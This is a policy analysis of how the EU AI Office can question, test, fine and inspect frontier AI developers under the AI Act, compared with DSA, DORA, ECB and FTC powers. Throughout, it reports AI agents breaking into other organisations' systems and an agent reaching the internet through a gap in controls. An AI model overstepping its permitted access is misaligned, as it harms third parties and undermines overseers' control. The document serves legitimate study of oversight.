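| Alert (Article 90) | Use the powers below to look into a warning from its scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete EU-wide risk, or a model that belongs in the systemic-risk category |
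| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | The information is necessary to assess compliance or for the panel's work |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | The answers were insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
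| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the company has had a hearing |

The Commission doesn't have to take every step. It can fine a company for neglecting its duties without first ordering the company to comply, and can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for an alert.

Suppose a French software company builds a product on an American developer's model and notices the model trying to get into systems it has no permission to use. The company can complain to the European Commission under Article 89. It must describe the facts and explain which rules it thinks the developer broke. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened just before enforcement began. If the Commission opens a case on the complaint, it must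 let the company comment before closing the case without a fine.

Only companies that build on the model have a formal right to complain under Article 89. If the model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could write to the AI Office but would not have this right. The public has a separate complaint tool, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes it as covering AI systems rather than models.

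The same announcement describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with providers of AI systems or models. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. A researcher in San Francisco would find those protections harder to rely on than one in Paris, and California's law doesn't cover reports to Brussels. The AI Office could use the channel to learn of the kind of vague worry that a resident inspector might overhear, but only if an employee considers it serious enough to report to a foreign regulator.

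The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. It can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs from companies, but it has no powers of its own over them.

The Commission can then send the developer a request for information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's amended text, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act sets no minimum or maximum time for the reply. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent.

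The request can cover any information necessary to assess whether the company is complying with the Act, including information that isn't in the company's existing documents. The AI Office could ask the American developer for its incident logs, or for a written account of who reviewed a particular alert and why they let a test continue.

### How the Commission can test a model

If the developer's answers are not good enough, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model. *Article 92* in the European Commission's amended text requires the Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but not to get the Board's consent. The Commission can demand access to the model through an ordinary programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

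The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, go considerably further. Access may extend to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and evaluators may be able to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. They can be given every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a company can't spoil an evaluation with a slow connection. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators did, which would stop the company from learning the Commission's tests and training its next model to pass them.

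On paper, this is deeper access to a model than the American government's testers at CAISI can demand, since they depend on the developer's consent. The comparison with METR's team at Anthropic is less simple, because METR can talk to staff and read some of their internal discussions, while the EU rules mostly cover the model and the machines around it. The Commission can specify the access it needs, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose, whereas METR can explore without deciding in advance what to look for.

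The Commission can appoint outside experts, from its scientific panel or through an open call, to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months. An organisation like METR, which has worked closely with several developers, might therefore struggle to qualify, although a past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

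One clause of the regulation that could matter for continuous monitoring requires the Commission to define the method and duration of any "real or near real-time" sharing of information through programming interfaces. In principle, a developer could send the AI Office a live feed of security alerts from its test environment. But the clause governs only how such information reaches the Commission. To demand the feed, the Commission would still have to show that the feed was necessary to assess compliance or a systemic risk.

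### Orders, hearings and fines

Suppose the evaluation shows that the American model often breaks into systems without permission. If the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Oddly, the article sets only the general condition that these more drastic steps be necessary and appropriate, though EU law would also require them to be proportionate.

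The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company can be fined for ignoring one. Before making a request, the AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and end the matter. This would spare the developer a public order and save the Commission from having to prove its case in court. An order to withdraw the model would take it away only from European customers, and would not by itself stop the developer from training it further or using it internally.

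Article 94 also gives the company rights taken from EU product-safety law. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the authority can act before hearing the company, but must then hear it as soon as possible.

The implementing regulation adds a faster option. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before opening a case for a fine, and can keep a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. This is a lower threshold than the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the American Frontier Act, though the Commission must identify a breach as well as a danger.

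A company might challenge this power in court. The Commission wrote the regulation under two clauses of the Act that allow it to set rules for evaluations and for fining procedures, and neither clause mentions emergency bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out a quick procedure for doing so. No court has decided this yet.

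Before the Commission can fine the company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file if they agree to keep it confidential.

*Article 101* in the European Commission's amended text caps fines at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the American developer had turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A developer with turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, since 3 per cent of its turnover is only €6 million. The two limits are equal when turnover is €500 million.

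Fines are based on the previous year's turnover, so they weigh less on a company that is growing fast. If the American developer's sales doubled to €40 billion in the year of the fine, €600 million would be 1.5 per cent of that year's sales. The Act mentions periodic penalty payments but doesn't set a daily rate. Under the Frontier Act, by contrast, a company that disobeyed a stop order could owe up to $10 million a day. At that rate, the total would be comparable to the €600 million fine in two to three months.

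The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, disobeying an order and refusing access to a model. A developer therefore couldn't limit its losses by hiding evidence and paying a smaller fine for obstruction. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose one. Each new step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

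### Interviews, premises and the products built on models

Neither the articles on models nor the implementing regulation gives the Commission an explicit power to interview a developer's staff or enter its premises. Under Article 91, the company's authorised representatives answer the Commission's questions, and its lawyers may answer on their behalf. The Commission could ask the company why an engineer dismissed an alert, but it has no express right to question the engineer directly.

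Even so, McNeil reported for the Associated Press that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations (*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). McNeil doesn't cite a legal basis. The Commission can invite people to talk, and a company that wants to look cooperative might agree. The Commission might also argue that its general power to monitor compliance covers interviews. But a company could easily challenge a compulsory interview that rested on such a vague power, particularly since the regulation spells out other kinds of access in detail.

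Employee-level access to a model doesn't give the Commission a right to enter the developer's premises either. If a developer keeps its most sensitive systems on isolated machines, the Commission's experts might have to visit to use them, but they would be there to evaluate a particular model and would leave when they had finished. These rules don't provide for a standing presence like the expert team Hungary has proposed.

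Supervision works differently for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on general-purpose models. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that national authorities supervise all other systems, as well as some that would otherwise fall to the AI Office, such as those that courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions use.

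The original 2024 Act gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over AI systems built by the developer of their underlying model. EU law lets such authorities enter business premises and make unannounced inspections. While negotiating the 2026 amendments, the member states proposed detailed inspection rules. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that their draft would have given the Office's representatives an extended right of access to AI operators' "premises, documents, employees and data".

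Any rights of entry the AI Office has therefore come from its role in supervising AI systems. That role covers matters such as whether a chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine. An official who visited OpenAI to check ChatGPT's compliance would have no clear authority to question researchers about the risks of an unreleased model.

Requests for information also differ between systems and models. A company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request about a system, but it can be fined for a false reply, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can follow up with a more formal decision. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and a developer that ignores any request under it risks a fine.

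### The first four months

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, although sources give different dates for its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the EU, gives the date as 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th.

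The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that they went to more than 30 AI companies and covered two main areas. Regnier gave that figure as the total, but Mondaq applies the figure of 30 only to companies that received questions about copyright.

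One set of questions covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients, and Regnier wouldn't say at first whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes that they were less simple than the title suggests.

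The Commission took a harsher tone in mid-September, when a spokesman said it was high time for developers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a further round of questions, reported in November, about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that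 new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

An inspector at either company would have wanted to ask these questions in July. The Commission sent each company two requests and received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). That was four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Commission couldn't have compelled an answer before August, but most of the delay came after that.

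In December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of early December, it had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

A case would also have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that it covers internal tests that went wrong. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might instead count as failures of risk assessment, and Article 55 does require developers to assess risks from a model's development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over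 lab incidents* (2026) raised the same uncertainty in October, and a court may eventually have to settle it.

### The AI Office's staff

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Other counts are similar. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety. The office can also draw on the scientific panel, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise it on testing models.

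The two main teams have 72 people between them to oversee five or six frontier developers, many smaller companies, copyright policies and training summaries. That would be a respectable number if they only had to watch the frontier developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI put the number working on enforcement at only about 35.

McNeil says 38 more people are joining the office, but Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If all 38 recruits joined the two main teams, those teams would have 110 people, a little over two-thirds of that target.

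More staff would also help with testing. A request for information takes the Commission little effort, because the company does most of the work. An evaluation needs people who can run a frontier model, design tests that its developer hasn't already tried and defend the results in court. The AI Office cannot yet make full use of its rights of access to models. The Commission plans to help set up an EU evaluation capacity to support the office, and if it works, the office could make much better use of Article 92.

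### The dispute over the pace of enforcement

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the European Commission's first tool of choice. In these talks, which began in 2025, AI Office staff discuss a developer's methods for assessing and reducing systemic risks and suggest improvements. The Commission says it is deliberately cautious and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talks aren't enough. It said this approach would not change in August.

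There are good reasons to work like this. The rules are new, and engineers may explain more in an informal meeting than lawyers would allow in a formal reply. A badly prepared fine could also collapse in court and weaken the next one. According to Arab48, Virkkunen said that the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control and that the Act covers the whole life of a model.

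Despite these dialogues, an AI Office official complained in March that the larger developers were hesitant to share information, even for the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Because the talks are private, outsiders can't tell which practices they have improved. Frequent meetings may also not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having many with its supervisors.

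Critics have pressed the Commission to act sooner. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, said in July that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence". SaferAI and other groups wrote to the Commission's leaders before enforcement began, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet thought the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

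In November, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. They were joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify details such as computing use and test results.

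The complaint about self-declaration is more serious, because even a faster Commission could ask a developer good questions and get careful but incomplete answers. The threat of a fine discourages lying only if someone can discover the lie, and it doesn't help with faults the developer hasn't noticed. Anthropic could have truthfully said in early July that it knew of no break-ins by its models, because it found the first of them later that month. The Commission could have checked the model under Article 92, but that would not necessarily have revealed a mistake in an outside firm's test environment.

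Politics may also be slowing the Commission down. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations. The Commission hasn't said that this affects its timing. Bloomberg's sources expect it to open the two cases by January, just within Touzet's six months, which end in early February 2027.

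## Whether existing European powers could replace a new law

People who say Europe already has the answer may be making any of three claims. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, believes the EU can monitor developers closely without a new law. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) presents European enforcement powers, combined with British technical expertise, as a model for how governments should respond to AI. The boldest claim is that European enforcement already protects everyone, because developers want European customers and would rather follow one set of rules worldwide. This claim applies the legal scholar Anu Bradford's idea of the "Brussels effect" to AI.

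### Whether the EU needs a new law

Virkkunen bases her claim on how much the AI Act covers and, according to Arab48, also cited advice from the Commission's scientific panel. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, criticises the Commission's performance more than its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his complaint that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. If he is right, more staff and quicker decisions would help more than adding another article to the Act.

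The Hungarian government wants a new power. It proposes a team of EU experts that would assess models during development and could halt a dangerous one. Assessing models and halting them require different legal bases.

The team could do some of its assessments under Article 92 if the Commission appointed its members as outside experts. But each evaluation needs its own justification, and the experts lose access when the evaluation ends. The article doesn't let anyone join a developer's daily work as a precaution.

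Companies could also agree to host the team, and that agreement could be harder to withdraw than Anthropic's invitation to METR. If the Commission opens the cases it is reportedly planning against OpenAI and Anthropic, either company could offer to admit European evaluators for, say, two years. The Commission could make the offer binding under Article 93 if hosting evaluators counts as a way to reduce a systemic risk. The obligation would cover only the company that made the offer.

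The AI Office is exploring a broader arrangement. On 27 November it announced an online workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluations, such as METR's at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, logs of internal use and incident records, how long they should stay, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them. The answers could go into the next version of the Code of Practice without any change to the Act. Signatories would then have a strong reason to admit evaluators, but Meta, which refused to sign the current Code, could refuse again.

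The workshop may also cover evaluators' independence, which is already in dispute. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

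Even independent evaluators with full access would have to decide what to measure a company against. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers still define many of the terms on which officials judge them. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was able to do the task but unwilling. This was a cautious choice, since another developer could count refusals as failures and report a model that looked less dangerous. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such judgements and to have each developer explain its own.

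Giving Hungary's team the power to halt a model would require an amendment, because the Act lets only the Commission restrict one. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has also limited how far EU institutions can hand discretionary powers to other bodies. Lawmakers could avoid that problem by having the team recommend a halt and the Commission decide within a day.

Much of the wording for an on-site power already exists. Since July, Article 75a has let the AI Office conduct "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" when it supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Office can also interview people during an inspection, according to Mondaq. Lawmakers could extend these powers from systems to models. The July amendments became law about eight months after the Commission proposed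 them in November 2025. But they mostly postponed or simplified companies' duties, and an amendment that added inspectors would probably meet more resistance.

The AI Office would have little to check if it tried to avoid an amendment by inspecting a developer's internal research agent as an AI system under Article 75a, because the Act places few duties on such an agent. The Act counts a company as putting a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use, but only if that use is in the EU. In the preamble to the July amendments, the European Parliament and Council also rule out using one of the Office's general powers to get around the limits on another.

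Virkkunen's claim therefore holds up well for questioning developers and testing their models, but not for forcing companies to accept inspectors on site. The Commission could send inspectors only with a company's agreement or after an amendment.

### Inspection powers in other EU laws

EU officials have stronger rights of entry in other industries, though none of the laws below gives them a permanent desk at a company.

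| Law | What officials may do on site | Premises outside the EU | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Enter, copy records, seal rooms, question staff | No practical way to force entry | Mostly document requests and orders to preserve records |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Inspect offices and operation centres | Yes, if the supplier consents and the host country doesn't object | First 19 suppliers designated in November 2025 |
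| European Central Bank's supervision rules | Enter, examine records, obtain explanations from staff | Through cooperation with local supervisors | Routine since 2014 |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 69, Commission officials can enter such a company's premises and have its staff explain how its algorithms work. Article 72 lets the Commission monitor a company over a longer period by ordering access to its databases and algorithms, with help from outside experts. In its best-known cases, the Commission has worked from a distance. In January 2025, for example, it ordered the social network X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommendation system and requested access to some of its programming interfaces.

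The DSA now covers OpenAI too, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Officials could use Article 69 to enter OpenAI's European offices and ask about ChatGPT's risks to its users. But the DSA doesn't regulate how companies build or train models, as Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface points out in an analysis that Uuk summarises. Officials also need the company's consent to use information from a DSA investigation to enforce the AI Act, according to the preamble to the July amendments to that act.

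The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a closer precedent for AI inspectors. It covers the cloud companies and other technology suppliers on which European banks and insurers depend. One of the EU's three financial authorities leads the oversight of each critical supplier, with help from a joint examination team of specialists from EU and national regulators under Article 40. The team can investigate under Article 38 and inspect premises under Article 39, and the suppliers pay for the oversight through fees. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €550,000 a day, or about €100 million over six months.

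DORA also covers premises abroad. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year if financial firms are to keep using it. If dealing with the subsidiary isn't enough, Article 36 allows inspections of foreign offices that serve European financial firms, provided that the supplier consents and the host country's authorities don't object. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses are among the first 19 critical suppliers, so some frontier developers will soon have experience of such teams. It is too early to tell how well the teams work. Their power over a supplier's conduct is also indirect, because the lead authority can only make recommendations. If a supplier ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using it.

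The European Central Bank (ECB) has much more experience, as it supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the countries that take part in the EU's banking union. It assigns a joint team to each bank. These teams mostly work from their own offices, while separate missions spend weeks at a bank examining a particular subject. The ECB's practice supports Michael Bennett's view that supervisors can be dedicated to one company without being based there. The AI Office could already assign a few dedicated staff to each frontier developer, but it would need an amendment to give them the ECB's right to visit.

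### Four months of internal use before release

Suppose a developer in California has signed the Code of Practice and already sells older models in Europe. It finishes training a new model in January, uses it for its own AI research from 1 February, and plans to release it worldwide on 1 June.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to the new model before June. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in regular internal use, because companies connect them to tools and infrastructure. But the recital excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to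 the rules, and it excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

The company's lawyers would rely on that last exclusion and on the fact that all the work happens in California. Kwon and Casper would reply that speeding up commercial development isn't the kind of research the Act exempts. Neither argument is decisive, but the AI Office's would be stronger if engineers in a Paris or Dublin office also used the model.

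In February, the AI Office would know that the model exists, because the developer must give notice when it learns that a training run will cross the Act's threshold. The office would also have the developer's general safety framework, but nobody would be required to tell it that staff had started using the model. It could ask how the developer was managing the risks, and a developer that hoped to sell the model in June would probably answer. A resident inspector could read the internal risk review before staff got access and ask the people who wrote it to explain their conclusions.

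In March, the company trains the model further on its own code and lets it start training runs without human approval. Under the Code, a new permission like this should prompt the company to reassess the risks. But the company decides whether a change is significant, and Kwon and Casper warn that a long series of small changes may never seem significant. Then an engineer notices that an agent has been reaching the internet through a gap in the controls. The agent has done no damage, so the company doesn't have to report the incident, and the AI Office would probably hear about it only from a whistleblower. An inspector who read the team's problem log every week might ask about it.

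GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators start with how a company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Checking the first two would have led an evaluator directly to the March problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case using the Hugging Face attack. Tests of a finished model could not have caught that attack because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

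In April, an agent breaks into another company's servers. If this is a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code requires a report within five days, even for an unreleased model. The AI Office could then first demand the logs and might eventually require the company to reduce the risk. It could not withdraw a product that wasn't yet on sale, so its leverage would come mainly from the planned June release.

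The AI Office would also have to work faster than it did in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer its October questions about their break-ins until 24 November. At a similar pace, answers to questions sent in mid-April might arrive at the end of May, whereas an inspector could see the logs the same day. California's officials would by default receive a quarterly summary of the company's internal-use risk assessments, but the AI Office would not get it automatically.

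In May, the company completes its full risk assessment and prepares the model report that the Code requires by the time of release. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing other models. The AI Office would therefore get its first full account of the internal use four months after that use began. If the report showed an urgent danger and a likely breach of the Act, the Commission could try to keep the model off the European market, but by then the model might already have helped to design a successor.

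A resident inspector would add most in March, when an employee knew something that no rule required the company to report. In the other months, an official in Brussels could do almost as well with direct access to the company's incident list, its risk reviews and a record of what its agents are permitted to do. The AI Office could request all three, but if the company refused, the Office might first have to win the argument over recital 97.

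### What Europe can enforce in California

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, to whom the Commission can send its demands. The Commission can fine a Californian company and test its model over an internet connection.

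The AI Office cannot send officials into a company's San Francisco headquarters without permission. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. The AI Act's rules for inspecting AI systems provide for national authorities to help the AI Office when it acts in a member state, but those authorities have no power in San Francisco.

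The US Food and Drug Administration faces the same limit when it inspects drug factories in India and China. It can't force its way in, but a factory that refuses an inspection risks losing access to the American market. The EU could similarly make inspections a condition of selling a frontier model in Europe. That would need an amendment, and the US government could still object to foreign officials working on its territory.

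The US government would probably oppose inspections by European regulators at present. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States, and European inspectors would need American visas. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI rules and promised to keep seeking an agreement. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejects the idea that AI safety is a matter for other regions, according to Newsbomb. But *The New York Times* reported in September, according to Uuk's summary, that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow.

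If the Brussels effect were strong enough, inspections abroad would matter less. Bradford argues that companies apply EU rules worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate European version would be impractical or too expensive. Some duties under the AI Act fit this description. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft for Europeans alone, and if it satisfies the AI Office by testing a model for dangerous abilities, people elsewhere also benefit from the results.

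Developers can easily make other decisions separately for each market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new group of AI models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones for about five months. A developer could do the same with a frontier model and keep using it at home.

Leaving Europe altogether would be a much less credible threat. A developer with turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose €4 billion a year by leaving, more than six times the largest fine it could face under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Holding back one new model for two months would cost far less, because European customers could keep buying the old one. European officials would therefore have more influence over a company's long-term practices than over a particular release.

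Existing European powers would have the least influence over a model that its developer doesn't want to sell widely. Farrell describes how Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and shared it with a select group of American companies. Such a model can greatly affect Europe's security without reaching the European market. The claim that European enforcement protects everyone is therefore partly right about testing and security, but mostly wrong about internal deployment. Virkkunen doesn't appear to believe it, since she is still seeking an international agreement. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety, and the EU has backed the initiative.

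### Whether other countries could copy the EU

A government that wanted the EU's powers would still have to pass a law. Officials can adopt a test or a questionnaire on their own authority, but they need a statute to fine a company for refusing to answer. Copying the EU's text would save some drafting but would not avoid the political fight over passing the law.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, thinks the Act has proved adaptable. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models while negotiating it, and left much of the detail to a Code that the EU can update without reopening the law. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for such rules in 2021. He accepts that the results will depend on staffing and political will. *The New York Times* describes the Act as a former blueprint that has become a cautionary tale,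 partly because the EU has delayed key rules for high-risk AI systems. However, those rules cover uses such as hiring and policing, and the rules for frontier models took effect on schedule.

Britain has much of the expertise but can't compel developers to cooperate. Its AI Security Institute published tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and Farrell credits the institute's fast recruitment and its willingness to pay technical experts double the usual civil-service salary. But Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before release. A British version of Articles 91 and 92 would let officials demand access. If they also had a right of entry, they could inspect Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, which the Commission can't do.

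The United States could get more out of these powers than the EU does, because most frontier developers are there. American inspectors would not need a foreign government's consent, and Congress could apply the law from the start of training, as the Frontier Act would, avoiding the uncertainty over recital 97. The fines might be harder to copy. The Commission imposes them itself, and companies can then challenge them in the Court of Justice. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial before they face civil penalties. A company could argue that it has the same right when an AI regulator seeks to fine it.

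American states have their own approach, which Singer and colleagues hope will produce evidence for later federal policy, but the states could still add parts of the EU's. Article 91 would probably be the most useful addition, because it would let California's officials ask for the full assessment behind a company's summary. Some European methods need no statute. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, Chris Canal, whose evaluation firm has worked with the EU and British governments, recommends starting with specific threats such as biological weapons and measuring how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

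### How far the Federal Trade Commission's powers extend

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is already demanding information from frontier developers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

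The FTC can compel individuals to testify under oath, a power the AI Office lacks for models. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or drop a demand, and the FTC must go to a federal court to enforce it.

The FTC can act on what it learns only if it can show that a company broke a law written mainly to protect consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A developer that told customers about safety tests it never ran could be guilty of deception, but this would be harder to show if the developer had promised very little. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC might be able to argue this about the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have a much harder time with a model that had only done research inside the company and had not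 yet hurt anyone.

The FTC could monitor developers more regularly under Section 6(b), which lets it order companies to file reports even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. It could order each frontier developer to report on its internal deployment, much as the AI Office can under Article 91. The small number of developers would help, because federal law requires White House clearance before an agency sends identical questions to ten or more companies. But the FTC could not use Section 6(b) to test a model or stop work on one. The reports would also depend on its leaders' priorities, and President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

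The FTC could most realistically put a monitor inside a developer through a settlement. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order and to accept 20 years of outside assessments by an assessor the FTC had to approve. An AI developer could agree to something similar. If it refused, the FTC would need to prove a violation and write a precise order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to keep a reasonable data-security programme because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to manage AI risks reasonably could fail for the same reason. Even Facebook's settlement came 16 months after the FTC confirmed its investigation, while the Californian company in the example used its model for four months before release.
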